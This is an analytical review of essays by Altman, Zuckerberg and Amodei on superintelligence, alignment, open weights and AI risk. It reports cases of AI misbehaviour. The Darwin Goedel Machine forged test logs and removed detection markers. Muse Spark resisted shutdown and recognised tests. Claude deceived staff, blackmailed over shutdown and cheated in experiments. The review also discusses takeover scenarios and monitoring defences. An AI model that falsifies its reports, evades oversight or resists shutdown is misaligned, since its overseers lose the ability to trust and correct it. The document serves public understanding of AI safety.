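Altman does not make his forecasts depend on whether alignment is solved. He predicts in paragraph 21 that the change will feel manageable, but does not state the condition for that prediction until paragraph 22. Removing the safety passage would not require changing any date or prediction in the rest of the essay. Amodei also set alignment aside in 2024, but he told readers at the start that the rest of his essay was conditional.

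Research from the weeks before the essay shows why a guarantee is hard to get. Kahn describes the Darwin Goedel Machine, a program by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It reads the logs of its performance on a coding test, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and takes the test again. The researchers kept every version that still worked, even those that performed worse, so the program could branch off from any of them. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-Bench, a common coding benchmark, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

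The program also sometimes reported that it had tested its code when it had not, and forged the logs to match. The researchers then gave it points for doing this less. In many cases the forgeries declined, but in others the program removed the markers that the researchers used to detect them, despite instructions not to. The researchers caught this because they had a full record of its changes that it could not alter. The program was a limited system in a restricted environment and did no damage. But the researchers had tried a small version of what Altman's plan calls for, rewarding the behaviour they wanted, and sometimes the result was misbehaviour that was harder to see.

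OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) filled some of the gap five months after the essay. It calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and says that obviously no one should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them robustly. It also raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. It is clear about deployment but less clear about training, or about what a company may do with an unreleased system in-house, where AI would do the work of building its successors.

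The precondition was still unmet by September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He reported that OpenAI's newest model was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but acknowledged that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems carry what they learn in training over to new situations. Without such a theory, it is difficult to see what a robust guarantee could rest on.

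### Adaptation and freedom

Mowshowitz summarised Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and muddling through after that. He complained that Altman does not address the technical side of solving alignment at all. His other objections would matter even if somebody did solve alignment, because they concern what comes afterwards.

Altman writes that people can adapt to "almost anything", that society is resilient, and that although some things will go really wrong, people will learn from their mistakes. Mowshowitz answers that some events are like decapitations, which nobody adapts to, and that adapting won't let people compete with something far more capable than they are. Altman's evidence is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor guide, because earlier machines were tools that left people as the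 most capable agents, whereas superintelligent AI could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. He makes an exception for things that only count if a human does them, which is close to Altman's argument about people caring about other people. They therefore disagree about how much of the economy such work can support, but neither of them estimates it.

Learning from mistakes also takes time. When OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* pointed out that a company that wanted society to adjust would not release a new model until people had adapted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The problem is worse in "The Gentle Singularity", because Altman expects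 progress to keep accelerating and considers what would follow if AI did a decade of research in a year, or in a month. He offers no reason to think that courts, schools and parliaments would also speed up.

Mowshowitz also sees a contradiction between the two halves of the plan. If AI systems act towards what people collectively want, he asks, how can each user be free to direct them? Altman would presumably answer that society sets "broad bounds" by forbidding some uses, roughly as laws do, and people do as they like with the rest. But scrolling through a feed is legal and people choose to do it, so almost any bounds set by a free society would allow it. The feed is still misaligned by Altman's own definition. The AI must therefore either discourage a choice that the user is free to make or go along with something that people collectively don't want.

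Altman wants the world to discuss what the bounds should be, and says "the sooner" it starts, the better. Mowshowitz objected that Altman was passing the hard questions to society and in effect saying "you first", when he could have joined the discussion himself. OpenAI had made a similar request in 2023, when it hoped that the world's institutions would agree on very wide bounds and promised to experiment with gathering outside views in the meantime.

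### Calming an anxious public

Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid growth and technological progress, was friendlier in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. It treated Altman's essay as a well-timed answer to public fear. Amodei had been warning of 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. The newsletter read Altman as presenting a huge change as gradual and even mundane so that people would accept it more easily. It had some sympathy with the word "gentle", because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity, but it did not consider Altman disinterested.

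If Altman was answering Amodei's warnings about unemployment, that would explain why he spent more words on jobs than on alignment. It explains less well why he wrote so little about what he wanted done. Apart from the request for a conversation, he suggested nothing for readers to do, and in Witte's model, people who see little threat have little reason to act.

Altman never mentions extinction, biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI seizing control. The best defense of this omission is that OpenAI discussed these risks elsewhere, and a personal blog post about how the future will feel need not repeat them. Eight days after the essay, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to become able to meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats. It described how it would block such requests and said it would not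 release a model with that ability until it was confident that it had dealt with the risk. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* covers harms up to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policy ideas that a richer world could consider. Mowshowitz defended Altman's vagueness by writing the reply he thought an honest Altman would give. In it, he argued that such ideas force people to trade away things they hold sacred, and that anyone who names them before the choice is unavoidable only invites attack. Mowshowitz called this a strong argument, but it doesn't excuse Altman's silence about what happens if alignment fails. Altman could have promised in one sentence to hold superintelligence back until alignment was guaranteed, and that would probably have calmed people too.

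Altman was more forthcoming about catastrophic risk six weeks after the essay, when an audience member at a banking conference asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records his answer. He feared that an enemy of the United States would get superintelligence before others could defend themselves, and would use it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or break into the financial system. He said that his company kept warning about biology and cybersecurity and that the world was not taking it seriously. Loss of control worried him less, but he called it a very grave concern if it happened.

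He also feared that AI would take over by accident. People would come to depend on advice they could no longer understand, without anyone intending harm or the models rebelling. He described young people who would not make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and imagined a president whose best option was to accept a future model's recommendation without understanding it. He compared this to chess, where a human and a computer together could beat the computer alone for a few months, until the human only made the play worse. Mowshowitz had used the same history to argue against the essay's prediction that people and machines would slowly merge. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) reports that the worry remained in October, when accidental persuasion by AI troubled him more than an intentional takeover.

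The June plan has no remedy for this danger. The advice in the president's case is good, so alignment may well have succeeded, and giving everyone cheap access would only let more people follow such advice. Altman told the bankers that letting the AI decide might be right in any individual case, but that society would still have handed much of its decision-making to a system it didn't fully understand.

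## July 2025: Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence" and open release

Zuckerberg posted "Personal Superintelligence" on 30 July 2025, hours before he discussed Meta's quarterly results with investors. He promised that AI would give people more say over their own lives, about a week after Altman told the bankers that people might hand too many of their decisions to it.

Meta needed good news about AI because its Llama 4 model, released that April, had disappointed almost everyone. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted to raising the model's published test scores with specially tuned versions that it never released. In June Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.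 Wang and Zuckerberg then tried to hire researchers from rival companies, reportedly offering pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. According to Notebookcheck, the hiring caused some friction with longtime Meta employees.

Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) records what Zuckerberg told investors that afternoon. He began by repeating the essay's first lines almost word for word and added a definition of superintelligence that is not in the essay, AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Then he turned to the business. Better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5 percent in one quarter, and advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion in revenue. The company planned capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year. He did not mention safety until an analyst asked him about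 open source.

Meta's shares rose 11.5 percent in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. The essay and very strong results came out on the same day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the essay.

### The twelve paragraphs

Zuckerberg opens the essay on Meta's website by saying that the company's AI systems have started to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He gives no example there, but on the call he said that teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, so far in small numbers. Those agents are far less capable than an AI that could design its successor. But he also told an analyst that a system smarter than people cannot learn only from people, so Meta would have to find a way for it to improve itself. Recursive self-improvement was therefore part of Meta's plan. People who fear a loss of control worry about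 that stage more than any other, but Zuckerberg treats it in the essay purely as a sign of progress.

In the second paragraph, Zuckerberg asks what people will direct superintelligence towards, and the rest of the essay addresses that question. He says that 200 years ago 90 percent of people were farmers growing food to survive, and that technology has since freed much of humanity for other pursuits. In paragraphs 4 to 6 he promises that superintelligence will speed up progress in general, but says it may matter even more that everyone has a personal one that helps them reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends. In paragraph 7 he contrasts this vision with what others in the industry want. In the next two paragraphs he expects that people will spend less time in office software and that glasses that see and hear what the wearer does will become their main computers. In the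 last two he calls the rest of the decade decisive and says that Meta has the resources, expertise and users to build all this.

Zuckerberg discusses safety in paragraph 10. He first writes that the benefits of superintelligence should reach people as broadly as possible. He then says that it will raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta will need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". The next sentence begins with "Still" and returns to empowering people as much as possible. The two sentences on safety total 26 words, about 4 percent of the essay, compared with 32 words in his one sentence about smart glasses.

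He doesn't say what the concerns are or how bad things could get, and he mentions no weapon, cyberattack, war or runaway AI. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) lists AI becoming a force for replacing large parts of society as one of the risks. But Zuckerberg writes about that in the next paragraph of his essay, which is about what people will use superintelligence for. He treats it as a bad purpose that even a perfectly safe and obedient system could serve.

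Replacement is also the danger he emphasizes most. His sentences on the rivals' plan and the decisive decade total 71 words, nearly three times as many as those on safety. They also matter more to his argument, because Meta's vision would have little to set it apart from anyone else's without the threat of replacement. Cutting the two safety sentences would remove only a hint about open source.

### Who directs superintelligence

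Zuckerberg bases his case for individual empowerment on the history of farming. When machines took over most of the work of growing food, people decided for themselves how to use the time they gained. In his account, those separate decisions led to advances in science, health and culture. He concludes that superintelligence will do the most good if each person directs it toward their own goals, and that the danger is someone directing it for everyone.

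Zuckerberg uses the verb "direct" three times in the essay, and each time the only open question is who directs superintelligence, or towards what. He does not consider a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. Wide distribution would not make such a system safer, since even its makers could not control it. Seven weeks earlier, Altman had proposed solving alignment first and then distributing superintelligence widely. Zuckerberg keeps only the second step, and the word "alignment" does not appear in his essay.

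He also leaves out misuse. Most people will use a personal superintelligence for ordinary purposes, but a promise to empower everyone as much as possible includes the few who want to hurt others. In his July 2024 letter, he argued that institutions with more computing power would keep criminals in check. In 2025 he offers no answer, except possibly his remark about open source.

It is also unclear whether the user would be in charge. Meta would train the assistant, run it on its own servers and sell the glasses through which it observes the user's day. Social media feeds are already personal in that they are tailored in detail to each user's tastes, and Altman gives them as his example of misaligned AI. Zuckerberg told investors that day, as a success, how much more time people were spending on Facebook and Instagram. His essay promises that a personal superintelligence will know its user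 deeply. If Meta measured its success the same way, the assistant could use that knowledge to keep the user looking at the screen. The essay gives no rule for cases where Meta's interests conflict with the user's.

It still matters who directs AI. If researchers solved alignment, so that every system did exactly what its operator wanted, the operators would hold enormous power, and a small group of them could use it to take over a country. Technical safety work alone would not prevent that. But Zuckerberg describes centrally directed AI as an economic arrangement in which people lose their work and their purpose, and he never says that anyone might seize power.

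### The "dole" and what the rivals had written

In paragraph 7 Zuckerberg says that others in the industry believe superintelligence should be "directed centrally" towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on handouts, "a dole of its output". He doesn't name them, which makes the claim hard to refute. Altman and Amodei are the obvious people to check it against, since both had published their own visions within the previous year.

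Neither Amodei nor Altman had called the automation of all work the purpose of superintelligence. Amodei came closest. He expected AI to outdo people at nearly all work in the long run, but he offered this as a forecast, and it troubled him. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new ones. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) set Zuckerberg's essay beside a recent remark by Altman that customer support might be among the first jobs to go.

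The charge of central direction fits Altman badly, because his plan to spread superintelligence widely and leave users a lot of freedom is close to Zuckerberg's own position. It fits Amodei somewhat better, because he wanted a coalition of democracies to control the most powerful systems and decide who else could share in them. But the coalition was meant to defeat autocracies and had nothing to do with putting people out of work. As for the dole, Amodei thought a universal basic income would be only a small part of any answer.

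Zuckerberg's contrast does describe a difference between the companies' customers. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which often buy AI to get work done with fewer people, while Meta's products are for consumers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Wang similarly thought Anthropic and OpenAI were increasingly focused on governments and companies. Few people could have objected if Zuckerberg had written only that his rivals were building AI mainly for work.

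He also doesn't show that his own plan avoids a dole. If everyone has a superintelligence, employers have one too. An accountant whose firm replaces her with software may own an excellent assistant, but so do her former clients, who no longer need an accountant. Zuckerberg presumably thinks the assistant might help her start something new, but he would still have to explain why anyone would pay for it if their own assistant could do the same. The example of the farmers doesn't settle this, because the machines that replaced them couldn't do the jobs they took next.

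In the video that accompanied the essay, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*, Zuckerberg said that others wanted to automate all the valuable work, but he did not repeat the essay's mention of a "dole". In his opening remarks to investors, he did not mention rivals' visions.

### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* says the remark about open source stood out to many readers because Zuckerberg had made open release central to Meta's AI strategy. In July 2024 he had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later he gave danger as a reason for holding back, and he didn't explain what had changed.

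One explanation is that Zuckerberg's position had not changed. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that open release might stop being safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly. On this view, the 2025 essay applies a limit he had always accepted, and the only change is that he thought AI was getting near it. But his 2024 letter had already considered AI that could help individuals devise entirely new harms, and it still recommended openness. The letter does not fit well with the podcast remark, and in 2025 he took the position he had given on the podcast.

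About two weeks before the essay, the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, in favor of developing a closed one. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "our position on open source AI is unchanged" and that the company would continue to train both open and closed models. Siegler bluntly dismissed this as nonsense, arguing that a closed flagship model would be a massive change from what Zuckerberg had set out a year earlier.

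On the results call, Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg how his thinking about releasing models had changed, given how much Meta was now spending. Zuckerberg said it hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had always released some models and kept others. He expected the company to remain a leader in open source. He gave two reasons for holding models back. Some were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. And as AI approached real superintelligence, there would be "a whole different set of safety concerns".

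Only the second of these reasons appears in the essay. Engadget compared the first with a passage from the 2024 letter in which Zuckerberg had dismissed it, arguing that AI would stay so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a massive advantage. The first reason also weakens the second. If hardly anyone could run a model, hardly any criminals could run it either, though they might rent the hardware or use a smaller model trained on its answers.

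An opinion column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) interpreted the remark in the essay as being about business as well as safety, and as cover for an awkward change of strategy. Siegler had explained why Meta might want such a change: outside developers had not made Llama the industry standard, other companies had declined to share its costs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used Llama to make better models than Llama. He expected Meta to end up keeping its best models closed and selectively releasing older and smaller ones.

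The evidence for July 2025 better supports a commercial motive than a safety one. Notebookcheck reports that Meta dropped Behemoth after disappointing tests, and poor performance is not a safety reason to withhold a model. Open release had also posed little threat to Meta's revenue because, as Zuckerberg said in 2024, its business did not depend on selling access to models. Spending on the scale that Anmuth raised made it more tempting to keep the resulting models closed. Still, Meta could have had both motives. AI safety researchers had long disagreed about open release, as Nolan notes, with some valuing the outside scrutiny it allows and others fearing misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Whatever Zuckerberg's reasons, the sentence in his essay moved Meta closer to the position of those who feared misuse.

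### Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models, after removing some proprietary parts and checking for added safety risks, but would keep some of the largest closed. Muse Spark came out without open weights. Anyone could talk to it through Meta's apps, but only a few selected partners could build on it. Kahn pointed out that this made it more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold, since any business could pay to use those.

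Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for withholding the weights and says the company hopes to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg made a similar promise on Threads, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). When VentureBeat asked whether there would be more open Llama models, a spokesperson replied that the current ones would stay available. The blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026) took this to mean that Meta was not sure it would build more open models.

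A safety reason emerged three weeks later, when Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on 28 April. The company judged that without safeguards the model would count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Testers could not rule out that it would materially help someone cause the disasters described in Meta's safety framework. Meta therefore trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to catch people who kept trying, and began monitoring for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. It then rated the remaining risk as acceptable for release in its assistant, Meta AI.

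Those safeguards work only while the weights stay on Meta's own servers. Wang gave this kind of explanation himself in June, when he told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly around biology, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

The same safety report also weakens the explanation. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the difficult steps that usually hold an attacker back. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best open model. On biological threats it scored 50.0, against 56.3 for the open model, and on carrying out practical operations both scored 92.0. In 2024 Zuckerberg had proposed judging a model by how much it adds to what an attacker can already get. By that standard, these scores give a reason to withhold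 Muse Spark over chemistry, but not much of one over biology, which is the danger Wang singled out. These are only one set of tests, and a company can withhold a model it finds dangerous even if somebody else has released another. But the scores make it harder to believe that Meta withheld Muse Spark for safety alone. In *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), The Next Web considered it more candid to say that Meta was trying to catch up and did not want to show rivals how.

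Meta's testers also examined whether people can direct these systems, a question the essay had skipped. Loss of control is one of the three catastrophic risks in the safety report. In controlled tests, Muse Spark showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being shut down. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta found signs of an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, largely because the model was not yet capable enough to escape oversight.

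Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July 2026, and more developers could now build on it. This time Meta (2026) could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model posed a high risk in cybersecurity as well. By the next day Meta had still not announced downloadable weights for either version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta launched new models with open weights in August.

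### Critics and a defence

Two days after the essay appeared, Karpf (2025) complained in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* that it took 616 words "to say almost nothing at all". He thought "superintelligence" was a new label for AGI, a promise that had grown stale after ten years. But he found the unstated plan alarming, because Meta is very good at finding out what keeps people clicking and has far more data on how they behave than OpenAI or Anthropic, which becomes an advantage if AI becomes personal. Karpf also asked what people had done with the power AI had already given them, and noted how popular fake pornography and harassment had proved. He expected Meta, which had cut back the teams that deal with such abuse, to start badly and apologise later.

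Karpf was too harsh in concluding that there was no evidence that Zuckerberg had thought any of this through. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg worked through misuse step by step and arrived at a policy. A fairer criticism is that he abandons that policy in the 2025 essay without replacing it.

Supporters of open models reacted most strongly when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* describes concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that the closed release felt like a loss to many people, since Meta had done more than any other lab to make open weights normal. He hoped the company would reconsider, but he also thought that releasing a frontier model openly had become a fraught decision, and that competition, safety and regulation were all reasons for caution.

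Osmani's point also counts in favor of Zuckerberg's essay. A short statement of a company's vision is not the place to list possible disasters, and the one precaution it mentions is the right one for Meta. Meta was the only one of the three companies known for giving its best models away, and nobody can recall weights after publishing them. Zuckerberg warned his most loyal supporters that Meta might stop doing this, and a little over eight months later it withheld the weights of its new flagship model. In June, Altman had set a much more ambitious condition, a robust guarantee of alignment, but did not say what OpenAI would do if it failed to meet it.

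Withholding weights keeps a model away from criminals and foreign governments if Meta's security is good enough, but it does nothing about the self-improving systems inside Meta that Zuckerberg announced in the first sentence of his essay.

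## January to June 2026: Amodei makes risk the subject

On 26 January 2026, six months after Zuckerberg's essay, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he set out what could go wrong with AI. He reported that AI was helping to improve itself at Anthropic too, where it was writing much of the code and speeding up work on the next models. He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within a year or two.

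The essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The essay therefore opens with danger to the whole species. Amodei spends nearly all the rest on threats and defences, and says the future he described in "Machines of Loving Grace" depends on getting past the threats.

### Fifty million geniuses

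Amodei asks readers to suppose that his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. Its people think so fast that they take ten steps for every one anybody else takes. They might be hostile, a class of danger Amodei calls "autonomy risks". If they followed orders, like mercenaries, a terrorist could hire a few of them to cause mass destruction, and a dictator or company that owned them all could dominate the world. If they were peaceful and only took part in the economy, they could still put most people out of work or collect most of the wealth. Even if the world avoided these dangers, the speed of change might upset societies in ways nobody had planned.

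Solving one of the problems on Amodei's list doesn't solve the later ones. Altman's plan of June 2025 was to solve alignment first and then provide wide access to superintelligence. Solving alignment would deal with the autonomy risks on Amodei's list, but wide access would help terrorists by giving them obedient geniuses.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei treats the AI's abilities as fixed. A country of geniuses would immediately start building something smarter, so Mowshowitz thought that asking how people would live beside it for years was mostly the wrong question. Amodei does use this point when he discusses seizures of power, where he worries that whoever leads in AI could use it to extend the lead until nobody can catch up. Elsewhere he mostly assumes the geniuses get no smarter. This is a reasonable starting point, because a society that can't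 cope with 50 million geniuses won't cope with their successors either, but defences that work against the geniuses might fail against whatever they build.

### Three rules for talking about danger

Before describing any danger in detail, Amodei gives three rules for discussing them.

- **Avoid doomerism.** He means the belief that doom is inevitable, and also any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the loudest and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, and by 2025 politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the real danger was closer.
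- **Acknowledge uncertainty.** AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and some of the dangers may never appear.
- **Intervene as surgically as possible.** Companies should take voluntary steps at once. Governments should be more careful, because their rules bind people who doubt the risks and may be right. Amodei wants simple rules with the smallest burden that will do the job, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence arrives.

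Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, welcomed the rules in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He complained that American states were passing AI laws with little evidence behind them. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for example, wanted companion chatbots to remind users that they were talking to an AI, in some cases every hour. Frazier thought users might learn to ignore these reminders. He wanted laws to fund research into whether they worked, and to expire unless legislators renewed them.

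Frazier also asked Amodei to distinguish powerful AI from "Boring AI", his term for everything less capable. Amodei defines powerful AI early on, but Frazier thought Amodei later lost the distinction, so someone who read only an excerpt might want to regulate an ordinary chatbot like a weapon. The objection is fair, particularly because few people will read all 20,000 words of the essay.

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint, that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur to lower the standing of anyone much more worried than himself. He also found it odd that Amodei accused others of sounding like science fiction after opening his own essay with a scene from *Contact*. He blamed the backlash chiefly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. Neither he nor Amodei gives evidence for his account of the backlash. Amodei acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about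 AI risk for years, but he then attributes the belief that AI will inevitably seek power to "many who adopt the doomerism", which makes it easy to mistake a high estimate of the danger for a hysterical tone.

### Amodei's middle position on loss of control

Amodei thinks the country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it tried. It would have no bodies, but it could take over robots or pay people to act for it. The risk depends on whether it would try, and he rejects two confident answers to that question.

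Amodei writes that AI models have already flattered, deceived, blackmailed and cheated without anyone wanting them to. This is his answer to people who say that AI could not develop dangerous impulses because developers train it to do what people ask. They compare it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody expects to commit murder. Amodei compares training a model to growing something rather than building it.

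Amodei disagrees with those who say that a takeover is inevitable. They argue that developers train a model on many different tasks, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from people. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. In Anthropic's research, models seem to pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", during their initial training on human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas, and it can teach a model how to approach a task as well as what to achieve.

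Amodei himself argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it wins by eliminating the other players. His argument doesn't depend on any one of these scenarios, and it works even if each is unlikely, provided there are enough possibilities. However, he doesn't explain how to add them up, and he calls the probability "measurable" without giving a figure.

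He supports the argument with three experiments on Claude:

1. Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. It then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions.
2. Researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' leading models often did the same.
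3. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. They solved this by telling it to cheat whenever it could because that would help them understand the tasks, so that cheating no longer implied a bad character.

Critics say that such experiments trap the model in artificial situations. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. His reply works well for the cheating experiment, which used the same kind of tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real products. It works less well for the blackmail experiment, which tested how a finished model behaves, so it matters whether anything like the scenario would happen in real use.

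Amodei also explains why testing a model before release may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. A test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated.

Amodei doubts that many AI systems could keep one another in check the way people do. Companies train their models in similar ways, he argues, so the models could all fail together, and a few bad systems could do great damage wherever attack is easier than defence. Zuckerberg relies on this kind of balance in his August essay.

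Amodei proposes four defences:

- **Training.** Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains the values and character it should have. Amodei thought it feasible to reach a point in 2026 where Claude would almost never go against the spirit of this document.
- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers can identify tens of millions of concepts in Claude's network. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time, to see whether a part is about to break.
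- **Monitoring and disclosure.** Companies should watch how their models behave in use and publish the problems they find, so that others can look for the same ones.
- **Legislation.** Some companies will not take these steps voluntarily. In January he wanted to start with laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, both of which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

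The most serious criticism of this part is of Amodei's case against inevitability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, who denies that the argument for inevitability assumes a single goal. He says writers use the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that power would be just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals. Yudkowsky is right, and Amodei describes the opposing view poorly.

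Part of Amodei's argument still holds. If training shapes how a model pursues goals as well as which goals it has, a model might be able to work out that power would help and still not seek it, much as most ambitious people never attempt a coup. Mowshowitz expects such habits to disappear as systems become more capable, because he sees them as ways of coping with limitations. They therefore disagree about whether a character that developers instil in today's models would last in much stronger ones, and experiments on today's models can't settle that question.

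Mowshowitz also thinks "autonomy risks" is far too polite a name for AI taking over and everyone dying. He has a point, because busy readers will remember the label. The text beneath it is blunter, and Amodei refers several times to exterminating humanity.

### A genius in everyone's pocket

Amodei next supposes that AI does exactly what its users want. He calls it an amazing advance for everyone to have "a superintelligent genius in their pocket", which is close to what Zuckerberg had promised, and then explains how this could lead to millions of deaths.

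Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely go together. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise, which a powerful AI could supply. Amodei worries less about the AI revealing secret information than about it coaching an ordinary person for weeks or months and helping whenever something went wrong, as technical support does with a computer.

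Amodei also writes that the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses are online, but that some key steps and much of the practical knowledge have never been. This is his answer to people who dismissed the danger by comparing AI with a search engine, a comparison Zuckerberg had suggested in July 2024. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas.

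He also describes a more remote danger, which scientists warned about in 2024. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", like gloves. Existing organisms might be unable to digest one built from mirror-image molecules, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life on Earth. The scientists thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears a very capable AI could shorten that time.

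Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would attempt a biological attack, because it takes patience, may infect the attacker and doesn't suit most killers' fantasies. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he considers their reluctance flimsy protection, since over several years only one person among millions has to try.

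As the main defence, Amodei wants companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests and to add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. For some Claude models, classifiers account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, so he expects governments will have to require them. He also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' requests, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He expects less from vaccines and protective equipment, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise the response.

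Amodei discusses cyberattacks briefly. They are much less likely to kill people on this scale, and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up.

### Who might seize power

Amodei is probably more worried about the powerful than about lone attackers. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and informers, and they won't carry out some orders. With AI, he could do without them. Amodei describes four tools that could replace or strengthen them: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could read all of a country's communications, propaganda that adapts to each person over years, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

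He ranks the possible culprits by how serious a threat they pose:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, because these tools need so few people to operate that leaders could get around the usual safeguards.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which they could seize and use.
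4. AI companies.

Amodei admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group, AI companies. They control data centres, have the most expertise and can influence many millions of users every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he thinks they could, for instance, use their products to brainwash customers. He suggests that they publicly promise not to do this, not to build up private military hardware, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without answering to anyone.

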